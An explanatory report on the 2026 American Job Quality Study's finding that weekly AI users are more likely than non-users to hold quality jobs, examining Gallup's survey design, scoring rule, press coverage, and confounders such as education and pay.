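# Who benefits from AI at work: the 2026 American Job Quality Study and the evidence around it

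## What the October 2026 study reported

The American Job Quality Study (AJQS) is a yearly national survey in which the polling company Gallup asks US workers about their pay, safety, training, schedules and how much say they have at work, and scores their jobs on the answers. In October 2026 Gallup and its partners published the survey's findings on artificial intelligence. Twenty-eight percent of US employees said they use AI at work at least once a week, and 54% said they had not used it at work, according to Chalfant's *Polls show how AI is changing the workplace* (2026), written for the news site Semafor. Gallup's *The American Job Quality Study* (2026) reports that 52% of weekly users hold a "quality job", compared with 32% of employees who never use AI. A job counts as a quality job if its average score over five dimensions passes a cut-off and its score for financial well-being is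 not low.

All four percentages refer to employees, meaning people on the payroll of an employer who deducts their taxes. The AJQS also covers the self-employed, independent contractors and informal workers, and Gallup's figure of 41% in quality jobs is for this wider group of "workers". The two shares for AI use leave out about 18% of employees, most of whom presumably use AI occasionally but not every week, and neither the 52% nor the 32% applies to that group.

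### Who ran the study, and why

The 2026 results were released under the names of three organisations. Jobs for the Future is a nonprofit that works on education and job training. The Families & Workers Fund pools about $130 million from 25 funders to promote better jobs. Gallup fields the survey. The 2026 edition also credits the W.E. Upjohn Institute for Employment Research, a nonpartisan institute that has studied labour markets since 1945, as a partner in developing the study. Gallup's *The American Job Quality Study* (2025) lists the Institute among the project's four leaders and acknowledges support from the Gates Foundation.

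Much of that development went into designing the questionnaire. The Upjohn Institute convened the experts who led the design, according to its *American Job Quality Study*. They include the economists Susan Houseman of the Institute and Katharine Abraham of the University of Maryland, along with scholars of work and government from MIT, Cornell, Columbia and the University of Chicago.

The sponsors have interests of their own. Jobs for the Future and the Fund both campaign for better jobs, and Gallup sells advice to employers, including on adopting AI. Having academic designers gives some protection against a slanted questionnaire. Publishing the full data, as Gallup promised to do in the first report, would give better protection because outsiders could then rerun the comparisons.

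The project grew out of the earlier Job Quality Measurement Initiative, which brought together more than 70 experts from universities, business and think tanks to recommend better ways of measuring job quality. According to the Upjohn Institute's *About the AJQS*, a group of foundations funded the initiative, which finished in 2023. The Families & Workers Fund coordinated the funders in collaboration with the US Department of Labor. The experts complained that existing statistics leave too much out. The government reports every month how many people have jobs and what they earn. Surveys that do cover job quality are often limited to pay and benefits, so they don't show whether a worker knows next week's schedule or has any prospect of promotion.

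Erica Groshen, a former commissioner of the US Bureau of Labor Statistics who joined the design team, warned in the Upjohn Institute's *Landmark study shows less than half of U.S. workers have a quality job* against becoming "overly reliant on long-standing metrics," which she said matter but tell only part of the story. Jobs for the Future's *The American Job Quality Study* (2026) reports that 81% of US voters said job quality should be a top priority in the organization's research with the polling firm Morning Consult.

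AI use and its outcomes became a main theme of the American Job Quality Study only in its second report, alongside the experiences of Generation Z, people with arrest or prison records, and businesses. The Upjohn Institute's *New national survey offers unprecedented look at job quality in the U.S.* reported the first finding the partners released, that 62% of workers lacked schedules that were predictable, stable and partly under their own control. The first full report, released in October 2025, found that 40% of workers had quality jobs.

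### Two rounds of questions

Gallup ran the first round from 13 January to 25 February 2025. It surveyed 18,429 adults aged 18 to 75 who had worked for pay in the previous seven days. They completed the questionnaire on the web or on paper.

Gallup chose at random whom to invite. An open online poll about work and technology would tend to attract people with strong feelings about either, which would make its answers less representative. Gallup drew on the Gallup Panel, a standing group of people whom it recruits at random and surveys repeatedly, and on a fresh sample of home addresses. Some panel members take part offline, so the survey did not depend on people who are comfortable answering online, which matters for a question about AI.

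Some groups are less likely than others to answer a survey, and pollsters usually correct for this by weighting the answers. If people without a degree make up 60% of the workforce but only 50% of respondents, the pollster counts each of their answers as 1.2 answers and each graduate's as 0.8. In 2025 Gallup weighted by gender, age, race, Hispanic ethnicity, education and region, using targets from the American Community Survey, the Census Bureau's large annual survey of households. It did not weight by occupation or enthusiasm for technology. If people who like new software were more likely to respond than others of the same age and education, the weights would not correct for that, and the survey would somewhat overstate AI use. There is no direct evidence that this happened.

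Even a perfectly run survey has some error due to chance, because another random sample would contain different people. The margin of error is a measure of how large that error is likely to be. For a share *p* among *n* people, the usual formula for the margin at the 95% level is 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). If a pollster repeated the survey many times, about 95 in 100 of the results would fall within that distance of the figure for the whole population. With *p* at one half, where the margin is widest, the formula gives about 0.7 percentage points for the full sample of 18,429 people and 1.9 points for the 2,560 part-time employees. Gallup reports wider margins of ±1 point and ±2.7 points, most likely because it weights some answers more than others, which makes estimates less precise than the sample size suggests. Margins are wider for small groups, reaching ±4.6 points for the 703 Asian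 employees.

The headline gap of 20 points between weekly AI users and never-users is far too wide to be explained by sampling error. If employees made up the same proportion of respondents in 2026 as in 2025, the survey included more than 4,000 weekly users, and the margin of error on their 52% would be around two points. That margin covers only sampling error. Gallup warns that question wording and the practical difficulties of running a survey can also introduce errors, and no formula gives the size of those.

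The second round surveyed 17,874 employed adults in the same age range between 26 January and 24 March 2026, according to *A majority of Americans have low-quality jobs* (Peck, 2026), published by the news site Axios. More than 11,000 people answered both rounds, according to Gallup. This makes the AJQS a panel survey, which questions the same people again in later rounds. About 60% of the first-round respondents took part again, and new respondents replaced most of the others. The Upjohn Institute says a third round will follow in 2027.

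Because some respondents returned, the researchers could track changes in their jobs. Jobs for the Future reports that 15% of employees who were in non-quality jobs in 2025 had a different employer a year later, compared with 8% of those in quality jobs. The 52% and 32% figures compare two groups of employees at one time, so the gap between them could exist without anyone's job changing.

Gallup surveyed people for about six weeks in early 2025 and about eight weeks in early 2026, though Semafor's phrase "two-year study" could suggest that it observed workplaces continuously. The AI results come from the 2026 survey and were more than six months old when they appeared in October. The 28% therefore describes American workplaces in the late winter of 2026, and any comparison with another survey's figure needs to take into account the months each covers.

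### What AI users said about speed and creativity

In the favourable part of the October results, employees who use AI at work report gains in speed and creativity, writes Jones (2026) in *AI Benefits at Work Unevenly Distributed*, Gallup's own article on the study. Revell (2026) writes in *Workers using AI are seeing major benefits*, a Fox Business report, that regular users work faster and find creative solutions.

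Both claims are respondents' own reports about their work, not measurements of what they produced. An employee who says AI makes them faster is comparing a task they have just done with a guess about how long it would have taken without AI, and even an honest guess can be wrong. An outsider could check speed by timing the work, but whether a solution is more creative is a matter of judgement, and respondents were judging their own solutions.

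Faster work improves job quality only if it brings the worker more pay, time or learning, or a more manageable load, and a statement about speed alone does not show whether it does. An employee who finishes a report in half the time may go home earlier, or may get a second report to write, in which case much of the benefit goes to the employer. Revell's "major benefits" does not distinguish between these outcomes.

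Who answered also matters. Jones writes about employees who use AI, and Revell about regular users, the people who tried AI and kept using it. Those who found it useless probably use it only occasionally or not at all. This is one form of selection, the possibility that AI users already differed from non-users before they began. Satisfaction among regular users is good evidence that AI helps some people in some jobs, but weak evidence of what it would do for the 54% who have not used it at work, many of whom may have jobs where it has little use.

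### From Gallup's wording to the headlines

Jones gives one reason for the word "unevenly" in the title of Gallup's article, which is that AI users are "more likely to already hold quality jobs". People in better jobs use AI more, and users report gains, so the reported gains go more often to people in better jobs. This does not show that a user in a quality job gains more from AI than a user in a poor one. Showing that would require comparing users in quality jobs with users in other jobs. Fox Business blurs this distinction when it refers to a "stark gap in who benefits most", because the gap Gallup quantified is in job quality between users and never-users.

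The word "already" implies that employees had good jobs before they started using AI. That order is plausible, since many of these jobs must be older than the AI tools now used in them, but the 52% and 32% would look the same if some employees had started using AI and then moved into better jobs.

Press accounts were a little further from the data. Chalfant wrote that the benefits of AI have so far been "concentrated among those likely to hold upper-level positions". Gallup's AJQS score does not include rank, though senior workers probably score higher on average, if only because of pay. A vice-president who never has time to finish anything and feels shut out of decisions may score lower than an electrician with good pay, fixed hours and a respectful crew.

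Weekly AI users are markedly more likely to have quality jobs than employees who never use AI (52% against 32%), but "concentrated" is also too strong a word. Nearly half of weekly users have jobs that fall short of the standard. Among people with quality jobs, those who never use AI slightly outnumber weekly users. They make up about 17% of all employees (32% of 54%), compared with about 15% for weekly users in quality jobs (52% of 28%).

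Peck's article for Axios appeared on 22 October, the day Gallup released the full second report. Peck opens by writing that only about four in ten workers "say that they have a decent job". Gallup classifies jobs using workers' answers to many narrower questions, such as those about monthly earnings or notice of schedules, rather than their overall opinion of their job, so a worker who is perfectly content can land in the non-quality group. Peck's summary of the standard covers pay and benefits, a safe and respectful workplace and a predictable schedule, but leaves out opportunities for growth and workers' voice. Leaving out voice is unfortunate in a story that touches on AI, because the questions on voice cover how much influence workers have over new technology, including AI tools.

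Peck, though, is more helpful than the other press accounts on the reason for the pattern, noting that AI use is more common in the better jobs "typically held by college grads". Education may therefore be a confounder, a factor that raises both AI use and job quality and so makes them appear together even if neither affects the other. The first round of the survey, in 2025, clearly shows at least the link between education and job quality. Gallup found that 28% of employees with a high school education or less were in quality jobs, compared with 47% of those with a bachelor's degree and 54% of those with a graduate degree.

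## How the study decides that a job is a quality job

All these percentages depend on how Gallup defines a quality job. In its 2025 report, Gallup set a minimum threshold for each of five dimensions of work and a rule for combining the results. It chose minimums because workers disagree about the ideal job. Gallup gives the examples of a young adult who wants chances to learn and a single parent of four who needs good pay and a predictable schedule.

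### The five dimensions

Financial well-being covers pay, paid leave and job security. For a full-time worker, the 2025 pay threshold was $5,287.50 a month before tax, or $63,450 a year. That is three times the federal poverty level for a family of two, which the US government sets by household size. The threshold is fairly demanding, since half of all employees earned no more than that. Employees must also have some paid time off, and workers must be confident that they could keep the job as long as they performed adequately and the economy did not change.

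Part-time workers can also pass while earning less than the threshold if they report no financial distress and don't want more hours to make ends meet, or if they don't rely on a second job to get by. Financial distress depends on the household as well as the job, so two part-time cashiers with the same wage and hours could receive different scores if one has a well-paid spouse.

The exact questions appear in the Upjohn Institute's *The American Job Quality Study (AJQS) 2025 Questionnaire and Constructed Variables* (2026). Respondents ticked a pay bracket instead of stating a sum, so their answers are less precise than the threshold, which includes fifty cents and falls inside the $5,001 to $6,000 bracket. Gallup must have either put everyone in that bracket on the same side of the threshold or estimated who was above it and who was below, but it does not explain which in its report.

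Gallup also asked about health insurance and retirement plans, but neither is on its list of questions used for the score. A full-time job with good pay, a week's holiday and no health plan can therefore meet the financial threshold. This is a large omission because many Americans get their health insurance through an employer.

A job meets the threshold for workplace culture and safety if the worker feels safe, respected and supported, has a sense of belonging, and has not experienced discrimination, bullying or harassment there. A serious work-related injury or illness in the past year counts against the job unless the worker now strongly agrees that they feel physically safe. Gallup asks about unfair treatment on nine grounds, including race, age, physical appearance and political views, and 24% of employees reported at least one. The question about bullying covers customers as well as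 supervisors and coworkers, so a shop assistant's job can miss the threshold because of how customers behave, even if the employer is considerate.

To meet the criterion for growth and development, workers need to see opportunities for advancement, to have had some training, mentoring or education in the past 12 months, and to agree that the job lets them learn new things. In Gallup's report, one of the training questions is about training "offered or paid for by your employer", but in the Upjohn Institute's questionnaire it is about training "that you paid for yourself". Gallup's version is more likely to be right, because Gallup reports that 45% of employees answered yes, and it would be surprising if nearly half had paid for their own training. The difference matters because training from an employer is a feature of the job, while workers who pay for their own courses may be doing so to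 leave it.

To measure agency and voice, Gallup asks workers how much influence they have, alone or with coworkers, over pay and benefits, working conditions and new technology, and how much they should have. Answers range from "a lot" to "none". The difference between the two answers is the voice gap, and a job meets the threshold if they match or nearly match across the three areas. A job therefore passes if the worker has no influence and thinks they should have none, but probably fails if they have a little and think they should have a lot.

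This makes the dimension partly a measure of expectations. Gallup found that 73% of employees with a graduate degree had less influence over pay than they thought they should, compared with 62% of those with a high school education or less. The gap is probably due to graduates expecting more influence, rather than having less.

Work structure and autonomy has the most detailed threshold. Workers must know their schedule at least two weeks ahead, unless they set their own hours. Their hours must not vary by more than 25% within a month, unless they choose the variation. Gallup also accepts a difference of up to four hours between the longest and shortest week, which helps people who work few hours. Someone who usually works 12 hours a week, but sometimes 10 and sometimes 14, still passes even though their hours vary by a third. Workers should also have freedom in how they do their work, varied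 tasks and enough time to finish them, and the job should not typically require them to work very fast.

The definition of a quality job appears not to have changed in 2026. Gallup's page for the second edition describes the same five dimensions in almost the same words, and the summary that Jobs for the Future published with Gallup still refers readers to the 2025 definition. Neither mentions a new threshold. The dollar figure for pay may have changed, since the government updates the poverty level every year, but that would probably have made little difference. If Gallup kept the same pay brackets, the threshold would have to rise by more than 13% to leave the $5,001 to $6,000 bracket. Gallup did change the questionnaire in at least one way, by asking respondents whether they used AI, which it had not done in 2025.

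### The scoring rule

Gallup scores each of the five dimensions 1 (high), 2 (medium) or 3 (low) and takes the unweighted average. A job is a quality job if its average is below 1.67, unless it scores low on financial well-being. Gallup gives no reason for the cut-off, but 1.67 is a third of the way from 1 to 3, so Gallup probably meant to pick out the best third of the scale.

Four made-up jobs show how the rule works. The financial score comes first in each row.

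| Scores | Average | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 2, 2, 2 | 1.6 | Quality job |
| 1, 1, 1, 3, 3 | 1.8 | Not a quality job |
| 1, 2, 2, 2, 2 | 1.8 | Not a quality job |
| 3, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1.4 | Not a quality job, because of the low financial score |

The average of the five scores is below 1.67 only if they add up to 8 or less, since 8/5 is 1.6 and 9/5 is 1.8. Five high scores add up to 5. Replacing a high score with a medium one adds one point to the total, and replacing it with a low one adds two. A quality job can therefore have up to three medium scores, or one low score and at most one medium, but never two low scores. Of the 243 possible combinations of scores (3⁵), 51 have a low enough average. The financial exception rules out five of those, which leaves 46.

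Some respondents skip questions or have jobs to which a dimension does not apply. Gallup still classifies their jobs if they have valid scores on at least three dimensions. In 2025 only 177 people, fewer than 1%, had too few valid scores for their jobs to be classified.

The rule also means that a full-time worker could earn somewhat less than $5,287.50 a month and still have a quality job, because only a low financial score disqualifies a job and this worker could score medium. Gallup's figures also divide full-time pay at $3,525 a month, twice the poverty level, and 27% of full-time employees earned less than that. A low score may begin there, but Gallup does not confirm it.

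### Three thresholds or an average?

Elsewhere in the same report, Gallup defines a quality job as one that meets the minimum thresholds in at least three dimensions. How far this conflicts with the rule based on the average depends on what a high score means.

Suppose a job scores high on a dimension when it meets that dimension's threshold. The job with scores of 1, 1, 2, 2, 2 then scores high on only two dimensions, but its average makes it a quality job. The job with scores of 1, 1, 1, 3, 3 does not qualify, although it scores high on three.

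Suppose instead that a medium score meets the threshold. Every quality job then meets at least four thresholds, because it can have no more than one low score. "At least three" would still be true, but it would be an odd way to describe the standard. The job with scores of 1, 2, 2, 2, 2 would also meet all five thresholds and still fail, so neither reading makes the two definitions agree.

The public methodology does not settle which rule produced the published percentages. Gallup lists the questions that feed into each dimension and describes the thresholds, qualifying several with the word "generally", but does not specify which combinations of answers earn a 1, a 2 or a 3. The Upjohn Institute's documentation explains how the researchers sorted people into employees and four kinds of self-employed worker, but not how Gallup scored their jobs. Gallup probably used the averaging rule, since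 it is more exact and comes from the part of the report about calculation.

The AJQS data are now publicly available, according to the Upjohn Institute's *Beyond the paycheck* (2026). An outside researcher could try several ways of coding the 2025 answers and see which gives 40% of workers in quality jobs. It would be simpler if Gallup published the coding.

### Where the measure overlaps with AI use

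Bringing AI into a workplace can change the answers to several of the questions behind the score. Suppose an office worker's job scores 1, 2, 2, 2 and 2, which just misses the standard. Her employer then introduces an AI assistant and holds a training session on it. She can now answer yes to the question about on-the-job training in the past year, and she is more likely to agree that her job lets her learn new things. If that lifts her score for growth and development from medium (2) to high (1), her average falls from 1.8 to 1.6 and she has a quality job, even though her pay, safety and schedule haven't changed.

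Learning something useful at work is a real benefit, and the survey was designed to count it. But to the extent that weekly AI users score better because somebody trained them to use AI, the headline finding that they have better jobs partly repeats the fact that they use AI.

Using AI could improve or worsen an employee's result on agency and voice, because Gallup's question about influence over new technology gives "artificial intelligence tools" as an example, alongside new software and robotics. An employee who chose an AI tool herself may feel that she has all the influence she wants, while one whose manager made the same tool compulsory may have a wider voice gap than before. Someone whose job involves no new technology can answer "not applicable".

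AI could also lower the score for work structure. If a company expects twice as many reports from employees who have AI, those employees may have to work very fast, which counts against the job. Gallup also asks how much employers track performance electronically, with cameras, handheld devices or software, but it leaves the answers out of the score. A system that times a warehouse worker's every task would therefore affect the score only indirectly, for example if the worker felt rushed or disrespected.

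Pay is probably the largest overlap, because higher-paid people use AI more. In a survey of American workers by the progressive advocacy group Groundwork Collaborative and the polling company Ipsos, half of those who earn less than $50,000 and have no college degree said they never use AI at work, while 80% of college graduates said they use it at least occasionally (*AI at Work*, 2026). $50,000 a year is about $4,170 a month, well below the AJQS threshold, so full-time workers in the lower-paid group miss it whether or not they use AI.

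An invented example shows how pay alone could produce much of the 20-point gap in quality jobs that Gallup found between weekly AI users and people who never use AI. In the example, AI has made nobody's job better or worse, and employees are divided into a better-paid half and a lower-paid half. In the better-paid half, 60% have quality jobs, 40% use AI every week and 40% never use it. In the lower-paid half, the figures are 18%, 16% and 68%. Within each half, AI users and non-users are equally likely to have quality jobs. These rates fit the survey's totals, with 39% of employees in quality jobs (the 2025 figure), 28% using AI weekly and 54% never using it. They imply that 48% of weekly users and 34% of never-users have quality jobs, a gap of 14 points.

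The real rates may be quite different. Gallup could show how much the overlap matters by publishing the comparison separately for each dimension, or by recalculating the score without the questions on training, learning and technology. If weekly AI users also had more predictable schedules and experienced less harassment, the study's definition of a quality job could not easily explain those differences.

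### Why measure more than pay

A narrower measure would avoid some of these problems. The University at Buffalo's *The U.S. Private Sector Job Quality Index (JQI)* (2026) measures job quality by pay alone. Its researchers revise it after each monthly employment report from the Bureau of Labor Statistics, and it stood at 84.17 for June 2026. Such an index is quick to update and does not depend on how workers feel about their managers. But because it uses only pay, it cannot distinguish between two jobs with equal pay when one is dangerous or has hours that change every week.

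The AJQS was designed to capture such differences. According to the Upjohn Institute, workers also value job security, manageable schedules, safety, good relationships with colleagues, chances to develop and a voice on workplace issues. Susan Houseman, who led the research team, told the institute that the survey gives a more complete account of jobs as workers see them. The institute also says that a broad survey shows how the parts of a job go together. Bad hours may come with higher pay that makes up for them, or with low pay that makes them worse, and a survey about pay alone could not show which is more common.

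Some evidence suggests that the score measures something that matters to people. Gallup leaves job satisfaction out of the score, so satisfaction can serve as a rough check on it. In 2025, 58% of employees in quality jobs rated their job satisfaction at 8 or more out of 10, compared with 23% of other employees. In 2026, Peck reports, 51% of people in quality jobs described themselves as in better health, compared with 35% of those in other jobs. Gallup also found that employees in quality jobs missed 15% fewer workdays because of illness or injury.

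These comparisons are weaker evidence than they seem, because the same person answers the questions about the job and about life, and a cheerful person may give better answers to both. Poor health can also keep people out of good jobs. The title of CBS News' *60% of workers are unhappy with key aspects of their job* seems to go too far, since nearly a quarter of employees in jobs below the standard are highly satisfied with them.

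Equal weights are also open to question, since few people would say that varied tasks matter as much as a living wage. Gallup's *Great Jobs Demonstration Survey* (2019) provides some support for equal weights. For that earlier index, Gallup asked workers to rate the importance of ten aspects of a job from 1 to 5, then weighted each aspect by dividing its average rating by the sum of all ten averages. Equal average ratings would have given each aspect a weight of 10%. The actual weights ranged only from 9.17% for career advancement to 10.59% for job security.

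Using workers' own priorities as weights would therefore hardly have changed the result. But this method tends to produce similar weights, because people can call everything important without giving anything up. If they had to give up some pay to get better training, the weights might differ much more. The AJQS does treat pay as special in one way, since a low financial score disqualifies a job.

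A single national pay threshold is also crude. Gallup acknowledges that many workers need more than $5,287.50 a month, depending on local prices and family size, but defends the figure as a conservative minimum that allows comparisons across the country and over time. That defence is reasonable for tracking a trend but less convincing for comparing places, because the same salary buys much more in a small Midwestern town than in San Francisco.

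Researchers have no agreed standard for a quality job. The MIT scholar Paul Osterman puts 35% of the workforce in what he calls "disposable jobs", according to the Fortune article *It turns out that Gen Z didn't quit on careers* (Lichtenberg, 2026). By Gallup's standard, about 60% of workers lack a quality job. Both figures can be right, because a job can fall short of Gallup's standard without being disposable.

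Warhurst, Knox and Wright (2025), in *Developing a Standard Measure of Job Quality*, argue that this lack of scientific consensus hampers efforts to improve jobs. They describe a standard measure that the UK's Office for National Statistics has adopted, and they use a new dataset to test whether it gives consistent results (reliability) and measures what it should (validity). The AJQS data are now public, so other researchers could run the same kind of test on Gallup's score.

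### Who has quality jobs

The share of workers with quality jobs rose from 40% in 2025 to 41% in 2026, a change small enough to be due to chance. The detailed breakdown comes from 2025 and covers employees, 39% of whom had quality jobs.

The share of employees in quality jobs rises with each level of education, from 28% for those with a high school education or less to 54% for those with a graduate degree. The share is only modestly higher for those with some college (33%) or an associate degree (35%), and the biggest increase comes with a bachelor's degree. Graduates are more likely to have quality jobs even though they have wider voice gaps over pay and working conditions, which count against them.

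Gallup found similar differences between industries. Fifty-three percent of employees in professional services had quality jobs, as did 49% in wholesale trade and 48% in financial activities. The share was 29% in leisure and hospitality and 26% in retail and warehousing. Men (45%) were more likely than women (34%) to have quality jobs. Employees aged 18 to 24 had the lowest share of any age group, at 29%. The share was higher among Asian (46%) and White (42%) employees than among Black, Hispanic, multiracial and Middle Eastern or North African employees, where it was 33% or less in each group.

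The West had the highest share of workers in quality jobs, at 44%, and the Midwest the lowest, at 36%. The national pay threshold may distort this comparison, because more workers meet it where wages and rents are both high, without necessarily living any better.

People outside ordinary employment, such as contractors and the self-employed, were more likely than employees to have quality jobs (46% against 39%). Gallup calls this potentially counterintuitive, since many of them lack benefits and have irregular incomes. The thresholds may partly explain the gap, because only employees need paid time off to pass, and people who set their own hours are exempt from the rule about two weeks' notice. A freelancer without paid time off can therefore get full marks for financial well-being when an employee with the same income and no paid time off would fall short.

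Some differences in job quality between groups of employees are larger than the 20-point gap between weekly AI users and people who never use AI. Employees with a graduate degree were 26 points more likely to have quality jobs than those with a high school education or less, and employees in professional services were 27 points ahead of those in retail. Groundwork Collaborative found that 54% of white-collar workers use AI at work at least monthly, compared with 21% of blue-collar workers, so AI users are concentrated in the kinds of work where quality jobs were already more common.

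## What the survey's figures can and cannot show

Revell's report for Fox Business had the headline "Workers using AI are seeing major benefits – but a gap is emerging". Readers could take three different claims from it:

- People in quality jobs use AI more than other employees do.
- AI users in quality jobs gain more from each use than AI users in other jobs.
- Using AI makes jobs better.

Gallup's figures of 52% and 32% support only the claim that people in quality jobs use AI more. The percentages could be the same even if AI helped users in all jobs equally and had never improved anyone's job. The word "emerging" is also unsupported, because the survey first asked about AI use in 2026 and a single round can't show whether a gap is growing.

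### Turning the percentages into people

The 52% is the share of weekly AI users who have quality jobs. The claim about use concerns a different figure, the share of people in quality jobs who use AI every week. Both shares are easy to calculate for an imaginary group of 100 employees who match the survey's results.

Twenty-eight of the 100 workers use AI weekly. About 14.6 of them (52%) have quality jobs, and 13.4 do not. Another 54 workers never use AI. About 17.3 of them (32%) have quality jobs, and 36.7 do not.

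Working out the rest requires an assumption about the share of employees who had quality jobs in 2026, because the published 41% covers all workers, including the self-employed. In 2025 the share for employees was 39%, one point below the share for all workers, so 40% is a reasonable guess for 2026.

| Out of 100 employees | In quality jobs | In other jobs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weekly users | 14.6 | 13.4 | 28 |
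| Never use AI | 17.3 | 36.7 | 54 |
| Everyone else | 8.2 | 9.8 | 18 |
| All employees (assumed split) | 40 | 60 | 100 |

In the survey, 52% of weekly AI users have quality jobs, but the margin of error is around two points, so the true share could be as low as half.

Of the 40 employees in quality jobs, 14.6 (36%) use AI weekly, compared with 13.4 (22%) of the 60 in other jobs. Assuming that 39% or 41% of employees have quality jobs, instead of 40%, changes each of these percentages by less than a point. People in quality jobs clearly use AI more, although nearly two-thirds of them don't use it every week.

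The figure for the remaining 18 employees, most of whom presumably use AI occasionally, is much less certain. In the table, 45% of them have quality jobs, which is between the shares for weekly users and never-users. That would fit a pattern in which job quality rises with frequency of use, but if the assumption is off by one point, the figure could be anywhere from 40% to 51%.

Researchers often express a gap like this as an odds ratio. The odds of having a quality job are the number of people who have one divided by the number who don't. The odds are 52/48, or 1.08, for weekly users and 32/68, or 0.47, for never-users. Dividing the first by the second gives an odds ratio of about 2.3. Weekly users are about 1.6 times as likely as never-users to have a quality job (52% divided by 32%), not 2.3 times.

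The odds ratio is the same in both directions. Quality jobs have 14.6 weekly users for every 17.3 never-users, and other jobs have 13.4 for every 36.7. Dividing the first ratio by the second gives 2.3 again. A researcher who believes that AI improves jobs and one who believes that good jobs lead people to AI would therefore calculate the same odds ratio, so neither can use it as evidence against the other.

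### How education alone could create a gap

Both researchers could also be wrong if a confounder such as education produces the gap. Education is a better test case than pay because using AI can raise pay, but most employees finished their education before they first used AI at work.

The following numbers are invented. Suppose that 400 of 1,000 employees are graduates, and that half of the graduates have quality jobs and half use AI weekly. Among the 600 non-graduates, 31% have quality jobs and 13% use AI weekly. Suppose also that, within each group, AI users are just as likely as non-users to have a quality job.

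| Invented example | Employees | In quality jobs | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graduates who use AI weekly | 200 | 100 | 50% |
| Other graduates | 200 | 100 | 50% |
| Non-graduates who use AI weekly | 78 | 24 | 31% |
| Other non-graduates | 522 | 162 | 31% |
| All weekly users | 278 | 124 | 45% |
| All other employees | 722 | 262 | 36% |

Weekly users are still more likely to have quality jobs (45%, compared with 36% of other employees), even though AI has not improved anyone's job in this example. The gap appears because 72% of weekly users are graduates, compared with 28% of other employees.

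A fair comparison with the real survey must also count its occasional users among those who are not weekly users. In the table of 100 employees, about 25 of the 72 who are not weekly users have quality jobs, or 35%. The real gap between weekly users and everyone else is therefore about 17 points, and the invented example reproduces about half of it.

How much education explains depends on how much more graduates use AI than non-graduates do. The example's rates of quality jobs are close to those Gallup found in 2025, but its rates of AI use are guesses. If 40% of graduates and 20% of non-graduates used AI weekly, the overall rate of weekly use would still be 28%, but the gap would shrink to less than five points.

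Education probably does not explain the whole gap, however. The 2025 rates were 47% for workers with a bachelor's degree and 54% for those with a graduate degree. If only education mattered, weekly AI users could reach 52% only if all of them had at least a bachelor's degree and about seven in ten had a graduate degree. That seems unlikely, because Groundwork Collaborative found that about a fifth of blue-collar workers use AI at work at least monthly.

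Other differences between AI users and non-users could add to the effect of education. Industry is one, since more than half of employees in professional services have quality jobs. Sex may be another, since men are more likely than women to have quality jobs, and *AI and Time at Work*, a Northeastern University report (Lazer, Uslu and colleagues, 2026), found that men are also more likely to report that AI saves them time. The employer matters too, because a prosperous company can afford both AI software and paid leave. Its staff would then have AI and better jobs for the same reason.

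### Which comparisons would help

The simplest useful breakdown would show the share of employees in quality jobs by AI use at each level of education. If graduates who use AI weekly were no more likely to have quality jobs than graduates who never use it, and the same were true of non-graduates, education would explain the gap. If a 20-point difference remained within each group, education would explain almost none of it.

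Dividing employees by education, occupation, industry, age and sex at once would leave too few people in each group. Researchers usually avoid this problem with a regression, a statistical model that estimates how job quality varies with AI use among people who are alike in those other respects. This would give an adjusted odds ratio to compare with the 2.3. A value close to 1 would mean that those factors account for nearly all of the association. It would make sense to leave pay out of the main model, because pay is part of the job quality score, and then to show how the result changes when pay is included.

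Comparing AI users with non-users in the same occupation looks feasible. Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026), in *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, used a national online survey to link workers' use of generative AI, which produces text, images or computer code, to their occupations and tasks. They found that people in many occupations use it, but in most of those occupations fewer than half of workers do, which leaves plenty of non-users for comparison.

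Economists' "exposure scores" estimate how much of the work in an occupation AI could do or assist with. Bick and colleagues found that these scores explain some of the variation in AI use between occupations, but far from all of it. People doing very similar work differ a lot in whether they use AI, so something other than the work must also affect who uses it. If users are more ambitious than their colleagues, or have managers who give them more freedom, they might have had better jobs even without AI, and a regression can't adjust for ambition unless the survey measures it.

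Outside researchers would need the 2026 answers for this analysis. They could also check how weekly AI users in 2026 had scored in 2025, for those who took part in both rounds. If most of their lead already existed in 2025, that would count against the idea that AI had recently improved their jobs, although some of them may have been using AI then too. Repeated interviews that record AI use each time are better suited to showing whether AI use or the better job came first.

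### Could AI have caused the whole gap?

Suppose AI is the only reason weekly users have better jobs, and only 32% of them would have quality jobs without it. AI would then have moved 20% of weekly users into quality jobs, or 5.6 of every 100 employees. If most of that had happened between the two rounds, the national share of workers in quality jobs should have risen noticeably, but it only went from 40% to 41%.

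This is a rough check and does not rule out a large effect. Many of the weekly users probably started before the first round, so the 2025 figure might already include any improvement in their jobs. Jobs could also have become worse for other reasons. Peck reports that hiring rates are down, which makes it harder to leave a bad job for a better one. Still, attributing the full 20 points to AI requires explaining why the overall share barely moved.

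The survey also leaves out people without jobs, so the 2026 results would not include anyone who lost a job because of AI and had not found another. Peck writes that human resources executives and workplace experts say a good number of employers are looking at whether they can do more with fewer workers as they adopt AI.

Layoffs could raise the share of AI users in quality jobs without improving anyone's job. Suppose ten people in an office all use AI every week, and four of them have quality jobs. If the company lays off five of the other six, four of the remaining five people have quality jobs, and the share rises from 40% to 80%. There is no sign that layoffs on anything like this scale produced the national figures, but a survey of people in work could not detect them.

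The score also does not clearly show whether workers fear losing their jobs to AI. Peck notes that the college graduates who typically hold the better jobs are the ones worried that AI will replace them. Workers answer the job security question on the assumption that the economy does not change, so a worried accountant might answer yes or no, depending on whether she counts AI as a change in the economy.

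### Do people in better jobs gain more from AI?

Some related surveys make it plausible that people in better jobs get more out of AI. In separate workplace research, Gallup found that most employees who use AI report better productivity, particularly in leadership and knowledge-based roles, where AI is easy to apply to everyday tasks. Lazer and colleagues surveyed 38,375 adults in the summer of 2026 and found that the time people say they save with AI rises steeply with education, income and seniority.

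But neither result is about quality jobs as the AJQS defines them. Total time saved is also different from the gain per use. Suppose AI saves a financial analyst and a receptionist ten minutes each time they use it. The analyst uses it 30 times a week and saves five hours, while the receptionist uses it three times and saves half an hour. The analyst saves ten times as much time only because she has more occasions to use it.

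Reported productivity gains also vary with the task. Kemp (2026), in *Organizational AI Adoption Jumps Six Points*, another Gallup article, reports that employees most often use AI for writing, research and problem-solving, but those who use it for coding and automation report the largest gains. If programmers are more likely than shop assistants to have quality jobs, AI users in quality jobs will report larger gains on average, even if programmers gain equally in good and bad jobs. A fair test would compare people with and without quality jobs who use AI for the same tasks and equally often.

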